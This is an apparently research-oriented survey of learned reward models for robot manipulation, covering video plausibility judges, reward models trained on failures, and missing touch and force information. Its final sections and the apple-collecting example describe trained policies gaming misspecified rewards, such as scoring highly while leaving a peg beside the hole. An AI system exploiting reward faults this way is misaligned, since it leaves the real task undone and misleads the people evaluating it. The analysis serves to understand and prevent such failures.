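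None of these tests counts collisions. The closest case is one plotted episode in which a plate's edge interferes with a grasp and disrupts the expected motion.

### Judges of generated robot video

Another group of methods scores plausibility directly. They were developed for world models, which generate video of what would happen if a robot carried out a given sequence of actions. These models train mostly on successful recordings and tend to show success even when the actions should fail. In a typical error, the gripper misses an object but the object rises with it anyway. Researchers can produce such cases by altering a recorded action sequence, but they then have no real video to compare with the generated one. A judge that looks for visible errors can score the generated video without that comparison.

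Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, built a judge of this kind by training a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, on 31,600 videos. Human annotators marked three kinds of defect in the generated ones. For each kind, the reward is minus the judge's probability that the defect is present. On 4,893 videos kept out of training, the judge agreed with the labels as follows:

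| Kind of defect | Example | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Part of the arm vanishes | 96.7% | 69.4% |
| Object | An object appears or changes shape | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| Interaction | An object moves without matching contact | 83.1% | 74.3% |
| Average | | 86.3% | 74.2% |

The two measures diverge most for robot defects, and rarity is the likely reason. Accuracy is the share of all videos that the judge classifies correctly, so if sound videos are common, they dominate it. Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight. For one class,

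F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Macro-F1 averages this over the defective and the sound class.

In an invented example, a judge reviews 1,000 videos, 30 of them defective. It finds 10 of the 30 and raises 10 false alarms, so its accuracy is 97%. Its F1 is 0.40 for defective videos and 0.98 for sound ones, which gives an average, or macro-F1, of 0.69. These figures are close to the published ones for robot defects, yet this judge misses two thirds of the defective videos. A judge that calls every video sound would also have 97% accuracy, but its macro-F1 would be 0.49. Li and colleagues do not list how common each defect was in their test set, but in a separate assessment of 960 generated videos, robot defects appeared in at most 1.25% of any model's output.

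The judge works well for its intended purpose. Li and colleagues used its scores to train their world model further. Three annotators, who did not know which model had made each video, then checked the results on 160 altered action sequences. Interaction defects fell from 48.1% of videos to 6.3%, and object defects from 31.9% to 3.1%. Because people counted the defects, the improvement cannot come merely from the world model learning to satisfy the judge.

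DreamTrue works entirely from images, and Li and colleagues warn that it may reward an interaction that looks right but is physically wrong when something blocks the view or the cameras cover too little. This could happen with the peg beside the hole if the block hides the peg's lower end. The judge also receives only five frames per second and is not told which actions the robot was supposed to carry out.

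That last omission matters because a video can obey physics and still show the wrong result. A generated video of a clean insertion has no visible defect, even if the commanded motion would miss the hole by 2 mm. Wan and colleagues use "outcome preservation" for the requirement that a generated episode end in the same success or failure as the real one. Li and colleagues tested this with 240 episodes from a physics simulator, 144 of which were failures. DreamTrue's videos showed success in 12 of the failures, compared with 26 for Ctrl-World, an earlier world model. The two systems differ in more than the judge, so the judge may not account for all of the improvement.

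*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the trained judge with a list of questions. A general vision-language model receives the original video, the task and a description of how the actions were altered, and writes eight yes-or-no checks before it is given any generated video. Three checks cover severe violations, such as solid objects passing through each other or floating without support. The other five cover finer points, including whether an object's motion follows from visible contact. A video's score is the fraction of checks it passes, but failing any severe check leads to rejection.

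Tu and colleagues combine this score with a second one for whether the video follows the commanded actions. When they trained the world model on plausibility alone, it tended to produce nearly static scenes, or believable motion that contradicted the commands. A static scene violates no physical law, so a motionless arm can score well on this reward, as it can on VIPER's. The error in recovering the commanded actions from the videos rose from 0.355 to 0.381 with plausibility alone and fell to 0.332 with both scores.

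Neither judge provides evidence that a robot's reward will fall when a real peg hits a real table. A real collision obeys physics, so a perfect plausibility judge should rate it plausible. Tu and colleagues state that failing the task does not count as a physical violation. DreamTrue's training data include 3,680 real recordings as examples of videos without defects, so if a peg strikes the table in one of them, the judge learns to label that strike free of defects.

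## General-purpose reward models trained on failed episodes

DREM and REDS need demonstrations of the task they score. A general-purpose reward model learns from many robots and many tasks, and a written instruction tells it which task to score. Its training data usually come from public datasets, which hold mostly successes because researchers record them to train policies by imitation and filter out the failures. Open X-Embodiment, for example, pools about a million demonstrations from many laboratories. *ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) built a reward model from this dataset and gave every original episode the top score of 5 out of 5.

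A model that always output 5 would make no errors on data containing only successes. Real models learn more than that, but successes alone don't show which details matter. At the end of a clean insertion, the peg is low, close to the block and inside the hole. The model can link the high score to any of these, and if it relies on the first two, a peg beside the hole also scores high. Mistaken scores tend to be too high because a failed attempt shares many of its images with a success, and training has linked those images to high scores.

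### Rewound video

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) creates examples of failure from videos of successes by playing part of a video backwards. Its model receives the instruction and the camera frames so far, and outputs a progress score from 0 to 1 for each frame. Only the first frame carries a position marker, because with a marker on every frame the network could infer progress from the frame number and ignore the image.

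Training uses three kinds of example, each with its own target:

- For a video with its own instruction, the target at frame t of T is t/T.
- For a video with the instruction of a different task, the target is 0 throughout.
- For a video that runs forward to frame i and then backward, the target is t/T up to frame i and (i − j)/T at the j-th reversed frame.

Suppose a video of a successful peg insertion has 100 frames, and it is played forward to frame 80 and then backward to frame 50. The target progress score rises to 0.80, then falls to 0.50 as the peg comes back out of the hole. The model trains on falling scores without anyone having recorded a failure. Zhang, Luo and colleagues chose this method because collecting real failures would add a heavy burden for the people who demonstrate the tasks. They need about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workspace,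 and add about 356,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment.

Like TimeRewarder's reversed pairs, rewound video can represent lost progress but not an impact, and it represents drops and spills only partly. If the reversal starts after the robot has lifted a cup, the hand carries the cup back down, whereas a dropped cup falls by itself. In a reversed pour, the contents rise back into the cup. Zhang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound clips are physically implausible, but argue that these should do no harm because the robot will never produce such a scene. That may be right, but the clips also don't help the model recognise a real spill.

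### Changed instructions and shortened videos

RoboReward, the model that Lee and colleagues built, receives a whole video and an instruction and outputs one whole number for the episode. The scale refers to the final state:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
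| 4 | Right place and intent, one minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

To make low-scoring examples from successful videos, Lee and colleagues change either the instruction or the video's length. To change the instruction, they have OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describe the video from one frame per second and plan how different commands could make it a failure. A smaller language model then writes one command for each score from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini rejects the set if the scores don't fit. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot would be a complete failure if the command were to clean the pot, but a partial success if it were to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot at least moved the pepper.

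The other method keeps the instruction and cuts the video off before the task is finished. The resulting dataset has 54,135 examples. It also includes 9,337 episodes from RoboArena, which supply real failures. In RoboArena, people run policies on real robots and score each attempt from 0 to 100.

Neither way of altering a success produces a bad contact. If the new instruction names a different hole, the robot has done the wrong thing (a semantic failure), but the peg still goes in cleanly. If the video stops early, it ends with the peg above the hole. The RoboArena episodes could include real table strikes, but the reward model gets only the overall score as a label. Since that score depends on the final state, an episode in which the peg strikes the table and then goes in can still get a 5.

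### How RoboReward and proprietary models scored

Lee and colleagues set aside 2,831 episodes, covering 14 types of robot, as a benchmark called RoboRewardBench. The original task descriptions don't overlap with those in the training data. A person checked each episode's label against the video, and the researchers discarded episodes whose labels didn't fit. That person also saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's explanation for it, which makes the check less independent than a fresh rating.

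The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the label. As a yardstick, if all five labels were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including these:

| Model | Rank | Overall error | Error on RoboArena episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
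| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 5 | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The larger RoboReward model started as Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, so the difference between those two rows comes from the reward training. That training put a fairly small model ahead of every proprietary one in the comparison. The newest proprietary model tested dates from December 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

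GPT-5 mini's second place may reflect its role in creating and filtering the benchmark's altered examples. That can't be the whole explanation, since it also beat GPT-5 on the RoboArena episodes, where people gave the scores.

Accuracy also varied widely between robots and tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's error was 0.395 on one dataset of picking and stacking, but 1.491 on a dataset in which the robot pushes and turns objects without grasping them.

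Lee and colleagues also trained the smaller model without the altered examples, using only the original successes and the RoboArena episodes. Its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, which is worse than always answering 3, while its error on RoboArena hardly changed, going from 0.806 to 0.797. The altered examples therefore helped with test failures made by the same methods, but made no measurable difference on RoboArena's real failures. Those failures came from one type of robot, for which the training set already had thousands of real attempts, so the experiment doesn't show whether altered examples help with real failures on other robots.

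Average error is also a poor measure of false positives. If a model scores nine episodes exactly right and gives a 5 to a complete failure, its mean error is 0.4, lower than that of any model in the table. Lee and colleagues found serious mistakes of this kind in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for physical reasoning. It gave 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and 2 to an attempt that opened it. It also gave 5 when the robot was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have put it.

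### Comparisons with real failures

*Robometer*, which appeared at a robotics conference in July 2026, uses failed episodes in comparisons that record only which of two attempts is better. Labelling the progress of a failed attempt frame by frame is slow and often ambiguous.

The model receives an instruction and one or two videos, with eight frames from each during training. For the first video, it outputs a progress score and a probability of success at every frame. For a pair, it also outputs the probability P that the first video does the task better. If the first video is a success and the second a failure, the loss from the comparison is

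−ln P

so the model pays 0.11 when P is 0.9 and 1.20 when P is 0.3. Other pairs set a video of the right task against one of a different task, or a forward clip against a rewound one. Successful videos also have the usual progress target of t/T. Failed episodes mostly have no progress target and enter training through the comparisons. One network produces all the outputs, which is how the comparisons can change the progress scores.

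Real failures can include any physical event, so this method could in principle learn from table strikes. But the label only marks a whole episode as worse than another, without indicating why. If every episode with a table strike also ends with the peg outside the hole, the model can predict the label from the peg's final position alone. If the robot recovers and inserts the peg, the episode may count as a success, in which case the progress target keeps rising during the strike.

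Brief events, such as a strike, can also be missing from the training data. *Robometer* stores at most 32 frames per video, so frames from a 20-second episode are more than half a second apart. When the trained model scores a new episode, its input always includes the current frame, so it may well receive an image of the strike, but it will have been trained on few such images.

The training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 episodes from 21 types of robot and from people. Seven of its sources mix successful and failed attempts and together supply about 140,000 episodes, or 13% of the total. Nearly three quarters of these come from simulators. In one simulated source, the developers produced the failures by adding random noise to the actions of successful demonstrations.

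### Tests on new scenes

The developers recorded new episodes at three institutions, and none of the compared models had trained on any of these recordings. The robots were only partly new, because RBM-1M also contains some of the same types, including the Franka arm. The text of the paper puts this test set at 976 episodes, while its breakdown by robot adds up to 571. People sorted the episodes into failed, suboptimal and successful. The main test asks whether the models' final scores put attempts at the same task in that order, using Kendall's τ:

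τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order)/all pairs

A value of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and 0 means as many pairs are in the wrong order as in the right order. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean that 82% of the pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47, and Robo-Dopamine scored 0.45 without the goal image it normally uses.

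GPT-5 mini scored only 0.19, although it ranked second on RoboRewardBench. In this test it had to estimate the progress of every frame from a shuffled video, a method called GVL (Generative Value Learning). *Robometer* attributes the model's better result on RoboRewardBench to that benchmark's coarse five-point scale and to scoring only the end of the episode. A model's rank on one of these tests therefore does not reliably predict its rank on the other.

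Training the model with and without comparisons and failures gave the following results on the new scenes:

| Training | Correlation of score with time in successes | Kendall's τ | Final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress targets only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added, no failed episodes | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed episodes added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column gives results on the usual test of a progress measure. These barely change while the model gets much better at telling failures from successes, so that test alone does not show the improvement.

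Rewound video contributed more than the real failures did. Leaving it out lowered τ from 0.64 to 0.48, and leaving out the comparisons with failed or suboptimal attempts lowered it to about 0.59. This may be because many failures in the test set consist of lost or missing progress, which rewound video imitates well. The episodes aren't labelled for impacts, so these figures can't show how the model handles them.

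### The failure detector

*Robometer* also turns its progress curve into an alarm. It computes the correlation between predicted progress and time over a short window, usually five frames, and raises an alarm when the correlation falls below −0.5. The size of the fall has no effect on the correlation, as three invented windows show:

| Five successive progress scores | Correlation | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
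| 0.60, 0.62, 0.61, 0.40, 0.30 | −0.88 | yes |
| 0.60, 0.61, 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 | 0 | no |
| 0.604, 0.603, 0.602, 0.601, 0.600 | −1 | yes |

The first window could be a dropped peg. The other two are stalls that look almost identical, yet only the one with a slight downward drift raises the alarm. An episode also counts as a success, regardless of the alarm, if the model's predicted probability of success reaches 0.5. If the robot strikes the table and then inserts the peg, a high enough predicted probability overrides the alarm. The peg beside the hole also passes if the model wrongly predicts success.

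The developers tested the detector on 100 episodes of a Franka robot arm, 70 of them failures, in scenes outside the training data. The rates below are averages over seven tasks. VLAC is an earlier reward model trained on about 300,000 human and robot episodes.

| Model | Failures detected | Successes passed |
|---|---|---|
| *Robometer* | 77% | 70% |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 69% | 63% |
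| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 100% |
| VLAC | 95% | 10% |

Robometer has the best balance between catching failures and avoiding false alarms, but it missed 23% of failures and wrongly flagged 30% of successes. Its detection rate for single tasks ranged from 100% of failures when moving a banana to 54% when folding a towel, where it also flagged 44% of successes. These single-task rates are rough because each task had about four successes.

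The failures in this test are split evenly between two kinds, and *Robometer* also gives examples of instruction errors. The paper does not report a separate detection rate for any of these.

| Failure | Predicted progress in the examples | Available numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped or spilled object | Rises, then falls sharply | About 35 test episodes |
| Stall, oscillation or early stop | Levels off or wavers | About 35 test episodes |
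| Wrong object or wrong action | Stays low | 97.6% accuracy at choosing the video that fits the instruction |

The 97.6% comes from a different test, in which the model compared videos of two different tasks. When both videos showed the same task, one done better than the other, its accuracy was 82.5%. Instruction errors seem easier to recognise, probably because the wrong object is usually visible for most of the episode.

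Failures that depend on contact forces or grasp stability are harder to detect. *Robometer* states that its model has no direct access to either, and may miss such failures until the consequences become visible.

### The case for collecting bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robotics researchers should deliberately collect and publish examples of failed, clumsy and even hazardous behaviour. Bad examples for text reward models, such as toxic language and faulty arguments, are easy to find, but robot failures take time to produce and can damage hardware. Laboratories also often discard or withhold the failure data they have.

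On picking up and placing objects, the reward models ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine put 72 to 77% of pairs in the same order as RoboArena's human evaluators did. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s percent on pouring and on turning objects to a new position, and to 52 to 62% on tool use, where guessing would give 50%.

Part of the disagreement could come from Tian and colleagues computing the models' rankings by adding up the scores of all steps, which can favour long episodes. A clean insertion that averages 0.5 over 100 steps totals 50, whereas a stalled attempt that averages 0.3 over 300 steps totals 90. The effect on the results depends on how much the compared episodes differed in length.

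Their closest case to a table strike doesn't depend on any ranking. A robot was instructed to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high scores that rose during the video. In another episode, nuts spilled outside a plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND continued to rise. These two examples don't give an error rate, but they show that a model trained on rewound video can miss an impact, as expected given what such video contains.

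The researchers then tested whether examples of failure help. GVL gets its scores by prompting a general vision-language model, so they could add examples to the prompt without retraining. They first added short descriptions of common failures, written from the evaluators' comments, then paired these with videos of real failures, and finally added frame-by-frame reward labels. Tian and colleagues report that real failure videos brought the scores closer to human preferences than descriptions alone did, and reduced harmful false positives. But the descriptions came from the same tasks the model then scored. The improvement is therefore good evidence that a model can use examples of known failures, but weaker evidence that it will recognise new ones.

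Fine-tuning provides some independent evidence that failed episodes help. Training the *Robometer* model further on RoboFAC, a dataset with 9,440 failed and 1,282 successful episodes, raised Kendall's τ on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.80. The same training reached only 0.10 when it started from the underlying vision-language model, so the failures helped most in a model that had already learned from a broad range of robot data. About 95% of RoboFAC's failures are simulated, so this result provides little evidence about the value of risky recordings on real hardware.

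Some kinds of failure take much more effort to collect than others. Ordinary failures take almost no effort to record, because imperfect policies produce them whenever they are trained or evaluated. Most attempts in RoboArena fail, for example. Most of the effort goes into labelling them well. SOAR, a collection of robot attempts with automatic success labels, had so many wrong labels and impossible tasks that *Robometer* filtered out 45% of it.

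Hard collisions are expensive to collect because each one can break the peg, the gripper or a sensor. Simulated collisions avoid the damage, but simulators only approximate contact. Staged collisions at low speed are safer, but they may not look or feel like the accidents that matter most. There is therefore a very strong case for keeping and labelling the failures that already occur. The case for staging dangerous failures depends on whether a specific reward has to detect them, and nobody has measured how many staged failures would be enough.

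More recordings will not help much if the labels leave out contact. RoboRewardBench has one score for the final state, and *Robometer*'s new scenes have three grades of overall quality. RoboArena has an overall score, a preference between attempts and a written reason, which may mention unsafe contact. None of the three has separate labels for collisions or excessive force, so none can be used to measure how often a reward model detects table strikes. *Robometer* suggests adding a separate safety output, which would need safety labels for training. People could label collisions by watching the videos, but labelling excessive force would need recordings from a force sensor.

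## Why a failed episode can receive a high score

Better labels and more failed episodes help only if the reward model's input differs between failures and successes. Suppose a robot tries to tighten a screw, and the model receives one photo of the result. Of every ten attempts that produce the same photo, nine leave the screw tight and one leaves it loose. The model has to give all ten the same score. If tight screws are labelled 1 and loose ones 0, the score with the lowest average squared error is 0.9, so even a perfectly trained model gives the loose screw 0.9.

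The model makes a different kind of mistake when it gives a high score even though the photo shows a gap under the screw head. Better training could correct this error because the evidence is in the input. The table sorts false positives by what is needed to distinguish them from successes.

| Cause | Failed episode with a high score | What could reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden physical state | The screw is in place but loose | A physical test of the result |
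| Missing history | The peg is in the hole but hit the table on the way | A record of earlier frames |
| Missing force | The peg goes in under damaging pressure | A force or touch sensor |
| Weak physical judgement | A block sits so far off centre that the tower will fall | Better training on the same images |

Better training could also correct many errors caused by data that contains mostly successes or by confusing one object with another, since the images usually show the difference.

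### Hidden physical state

*Training Robots to Evaluate Robots* (Huang, Hu and Jayaraman, 2022) uses the term state aliasing for cases where different physical states produce the same observation. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot hand has to close a door and turn a handle that moves a latch behind it. The handle is a cross with four identical arms, so it looks the same after every quarter turn, and any view of it fits four latch positions.

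Their solution is an interactive reward function. This is a second policy that handles the result to find out whether it is good, much as a person tugs at a table leg. Training has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell observations of successful outcomes from observations of the robot's own attempts, and train a first task policy on the classifier's score, D.
2. Collect the physical outcomes of this policy as examples of failure.
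3. Start the testing policy from a real success or from one of these failures, and reward it for actions after which the classifier can tell which one it was.
4. Train the task policy again. After each attempt, let the testing policy act on the result, and pay a final reward of D(before the test) + 1000·D(after the test).

On the door task, the testing policy learned to pull. A locked door stays shut and an unlocked one opens, so the classifier can tell them apart after the pull. With made-up scores, both doors might get 0.9 before the pull, and afterwards the locked door might still get 0.9 while the unlocked one gets 0.1. The final reward would be 900.9 for the locked door and 100.9 for the unlocked one. The testing policy also learned to turn a screw lightly in the loosening direction and to poke the bottom block of a tower.

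| Reward used to train the policy | Door locking | Block stacking | Screw tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without a physical test | 3.2% | 31.0% | 2% |
| Interactive reward | 64.0% | 84.6% | 82% |
| Interactive reward, with the test also used after training | 95.8% | 88.4% | 99% |
| Reward based on the true state | 71.4% | 95.6% | 87% |

In the third row, the trained robot checks its own work and keeps going if the check fails, for up to ten rounds. The researchers gave the classifier exact positions, as if from perfect vision, so the first row doesn't reflect poor image recognition. The classifier lacked only what no camera in front of the scene could show.

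The method needs real objects in a successful state, and the number varied from one tightened screw to 110 locked doors and about 7,000 stable towers. Towers needed so many partly because even a stable one can topple when the robot pokes it. The testing policy judged 99.2% of doors correctly but only 85.2% of towers. The screw was simplified to a valve that a motor locked in place to imitate tightness. Huang and colleagues found that the method had little or no benefit where images already show success.

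REDS has trouble with a similar task, screwing in a table leg, even though it uses a front camera and wrist cameras to reduce blocked views. Kim and colleagues suggest using image encoders trained on more varied robot data or designed to represent separate objects. These might help with the turning of the leg, which a camera can record, but not with the last fraction of a turn if a tight leg and a slightly loose one look the same.

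### Missing history

If an earlier strike on the table left no damage, neither a physical test of the finished insertion nor a final image of the peg in the hole would reveal it. A reward that scores every frame can lower the score at the moment of the strike if the strike is visible in a single frame. It needs memory if the event can be recognised only by comparing frames, or if only the final score counts.

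*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in a simulated agent that collects apples. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it, which makes the apple vanish. The reward model received one image at a time. An image without an apple could come from an agent that has just eaten or from one facing a bare wall, so the model cannot score eating correctly from a single image.

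The model had learned from curves drawn by people, which rose as the agent approached an apple. The best policy under this reward would be to walk up to an apple and stay there. The researchers therefore added a programmed bonus of 100, intended to detect when an apple disappeared. The agent received it when the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. However, the agent sometimes earned the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, and it could then look back and do this again.

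The bonus failed because it used past scores rather than past images. Eating the apple and turning away from it can both drop the score from 0.8 to 0. A short sequence of images could distinguish them, because turning moves the whole view while eating removes only the apple.

Rahtz and colleagues also trained a reward model on stacks of five frames, using people's labels of moments as good, unsafe or neutral. Agents using this model barely managed to eat one of the three apples consistently, while agents with the original reward and the bonus averaged two. The model could represent eating with the longer input, but only about 10 of the 500 clips in the first round of labelling showed an apple being eaten. A reward model for peg insertion could have the same problem if few of its training episodes contain a labelled table strike.

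### Missing force

Even a full video may not show how hard the peg pressed. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) tested 13 existing image, video and robot models to see how much information about force they contain. They used two collections of video with synchronised force measurements. In one, people open drawers, doors and cabinets with an instrumented gripper, and in the other, people remotely control robots through more than 140 tasks. The researchers trained a simple linear readout to predict the force from each model's internal features, leaving the model itself unchanged.

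Detecting contact is much easier than measuring its force. For example, a readout that predicts 12 newtons for each of three contacts of 4, 6 and 26 newtons detects them all, but it doesn't distinguish the gentle ones from the hard one. Its R², the share of the variation in force that it explains, is 0 because it predicts the average every time.

The models registered when contact occurred, but on the first collection most predicted its force less accurately than always guessing the average. The best, a video model called V-JEPA, explained at most 17% of the variation in force, using the camera near the gripper (R² = 0.166). With the camera on the person, it did worse than guessing the average (R² = −0.055). Further training on robot data did not reliably help. None of the 13 models is a reward model, and a more complex readout might extract more information. But a reward built on such features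 would start with little information about dangerous force.

DREM added wrist-force readings to a learned reward in 2020. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) learns progress from touch alone. It takes ReWiND's design, replaces the camera images with maps of how the soft surfaces of two fingertip sensors deform, and also trains on failed episodes, with a progress target of 0 throughout.

In a plotted gear-assembly episode, ReWiND's camera-based reward rose quickly and levelled off once the robot's hand reached the object, while TaRL's reward kept rising until the task was complete. Adding TaRL to the basic reward raised success from 34% to 56% on threading a nut in simulation, and from 37% to 97% on picking up a cube with a real robot. On the real peg task, success rose by 45 percentage points for picking up the peg but only by 10 for inserting it. The basic reward in these comparisons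 included no learned camera reward, so the gains don't show that touch is better than vision. In separate simulations, adding touch to ReWiND's reward sped up training and substantially raised success on peg insertion.

However, TaRL does not solve the problem of damaging force, because it divides all the deformations in a sequence by the largest one. Take two made-up insertions with the same pattern of contact, one ten times as hard as the other:

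| Insertion | Deformation at three moments | Input to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Damaging | 1, 2, 4 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |

Wu and colleagues deliberately remove the difference from the sensor data during preprocessing so that the reward carries over to other objects. A table strike might still stand out as a sudden peak if it happens at one of the 16 moments the model samples from the episode so far.

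A hand-written reward can take the size of the force into account, as the collision penalty of Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues does. *OmniTacTune* (2026) sets a similar limit on touch-sensor readings, using the average distance that markers in the sensor move. Contact that exceeds the limit triggers a large negative reward and a reset.

A system can collect touch data without using it in its outcome reward. *Physical Canvas* (2026) judges task completion from three camera views. A separate model, trained on deliberately mismatched pairs, checks whether the images and touch readings fit together. If a peg goes in under damaging pressure, the task is complete and the images match the touch readings, so both models can still give the episode a high score.

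A microphone could be a cheaper way to detect a strike. *MicCheck* (2025) and *Audio-VLA* (2025) both add sound to policies rather than to rewards. *MicCheck* found sound most reliable when contact produced a distinct and repeatable noise, as when the robot unplugged a connector. A peg hitting a table probably makes such a noise, but a microphone would not detect a slow, silent squeeze.

### Weak physical judgement

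A reward can also fail when the image contains all the necessary information. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested this with images of simulated towers of two to four blocks. In one task, the model had to judge whether a tower was stable. In others, it had to estimate how far to move a misplaced block that was either on top of the tower or on the floor beside it.

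The main experiments used a compressed 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the model family used to build RoboReward. The model was trained on 10,000 images per task in two ways: reinforcement learning, in which it tried answers and received a reward based on the resulting tower, and supervised training, in which it learned from correct answers. The stability task gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an unreadable one, so guessing earns about 0.5.

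| Training task | Test of stability judgement | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | New simulated images | 0.943 | 0.969 |
| Judging stability | Photos of real towers | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Moving the top block | Simulated images | 0.788 | 0.624 |
| Moving a block from the floor | Simulated images | 0.503 | 0.596 |

Both methods worked almost perfectly on the task they trained for but transferred poorly. The 60% result on real photos was below the human average, and it could be no better than guessing, because with only 100 photos the 95% interval is roughly 50 to 70%. The models that learned to move the top block scored almost the maximum of 20 on that task but slightly below 0 when the block was on the floor. The calculation is the same in both cases except that the distance is larger when the block is on the floor.

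A simple readout of the model's internal activations could identify stable towers even before the extra training, so the failure is not due to a missing sensor. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suspect that a few pixels along the middle of these images give the answer away, so the result does not show that the model understands support.

Better training is therefore a plausible fix, though training on one narrow task was not enough. The study tested fairly small models, mostly on single images, and did not use them as robot rewards. A reward model trained on many kinds of robot video may transfer better. But good performance on familiar scenes is weak evidence that the model will recognise an unstable stack or a badly supported peg in a new scene.

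### Better training or another sensor

A simple way to diagnose a false positive is to show people exactly the frames that the reward model received. If they can identify the failure, better training is worth trying. If they can't, the model may need another sensor or a longer recording, although a trained model can sometimes use cues that people miss.

Touch data can teach a model to find such cues. *PredTac* (2026) predicts touch from camera images and the robot's own state, then passes the prediction to the policy. On a real robot, policies succeeded in 70.0% of trials with predicted touch, 72.2% with measured touch and 21.1% with vision alone. Tristram and colleagues also improved V-JEPA's ability to track force by training it on measured forces, and the improvement carried over to the other collection of videos. In such cases, a robot may need the sensor only while researchers collect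 training data. However, a model cannot distinguish two contacts that produce the same images and robot state readings.

Touch sensors may be more useful than another camera once contact begins. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) compared policies that had touch but no wrist camera with policies that had a wrist camera but no touch. The touch policies succeeded more often on all three contact-rich tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on two. The experiment used one robot and one training run per policy, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

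The robot's joints can also supply some of the missing information. In *TA-VLA* (2025), an abnormal change in joint torque reveals that a part is misaligned or has slipped, and the policy tries again. In *Never Too Late for Force* (2026), a camera-only policy pushing a book into a shelf could not reliably judge whether the book was fully in, so it sometimes pushed too long or let go too early. A reward that receives only the same images could make the same mistake and score a half-inserted book as a success.

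## How optimisation turns scoring errors into behaviour

A reward that scores a half-inserted book as a success does little harm while it only grades recordings. Once a training algorithm uses that reward to adjust a policy, the scoring error can change what the robot does. Besides gaming, two terms describe how this happens:

- Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the training reward and the true objective.
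- Over-optimisation is training past the point where further gains in the learned reward lower true performance.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes misspecification, a fault in the reward, from gaming, or reward hacking, which exploits that fault. The term over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper on language models.

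A reward that gives 0.60 to a peg beside the hole, almost as much as to a real insertion, is misspecified even if no robot ever trains on it. If training makes the robot leave the peg beside the hole more often, the robot is gaming the reward. If insertions become rarer while the score keeps rising, training has over-optimised the reward. Gaming can occur without over-optimisation, because insertions and pegs left beside the hole can both become more common if they replace lower-scoring failures.

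### Why a rare error becomes common

In a hypothetical set of 100 peg-insertion attempts, 20 succeed, and the reward model gives each of them 0.65. One failed attempt leaves the peg beside the hole at an angle that happens to earn 0.95. The other 79 failures score 0.20 each. A test on these recordings gives an AUROC of 0.99, with only one failure scored above the successes.

In best-of-n sampling, the robot makes n attempts and keeps only the one with the highest score. It keeps the high-scoring failure whenever at least one attempt ends that way, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

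| Attempts per choice | Chance of keeping the high-scoring failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The reward is equally accurate in every row. An error affects a test-set result in proportion to how often it occurs, but picking the highest-scoring attempts favours those that the reward mistakenly scores too high. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection with every new batch of attempts.

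*CriticHack* cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one.

A short calculation, which is an illustration and not their theorem, shows what would make a low error reassuring. Assume that the learned reward is wrong by ε on average over the test episodes. Assume also that neither the trained policy nor the best possible policy produces any episode more than C times as often as it occurs in the test set. The average error under either policy is then at most C·ε. If the trained policy has the highest average learned reward available, its regret is at most

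2·C·ε

because the reward can overrate the trained policy by C·ε and underrate the best one by C·ε.

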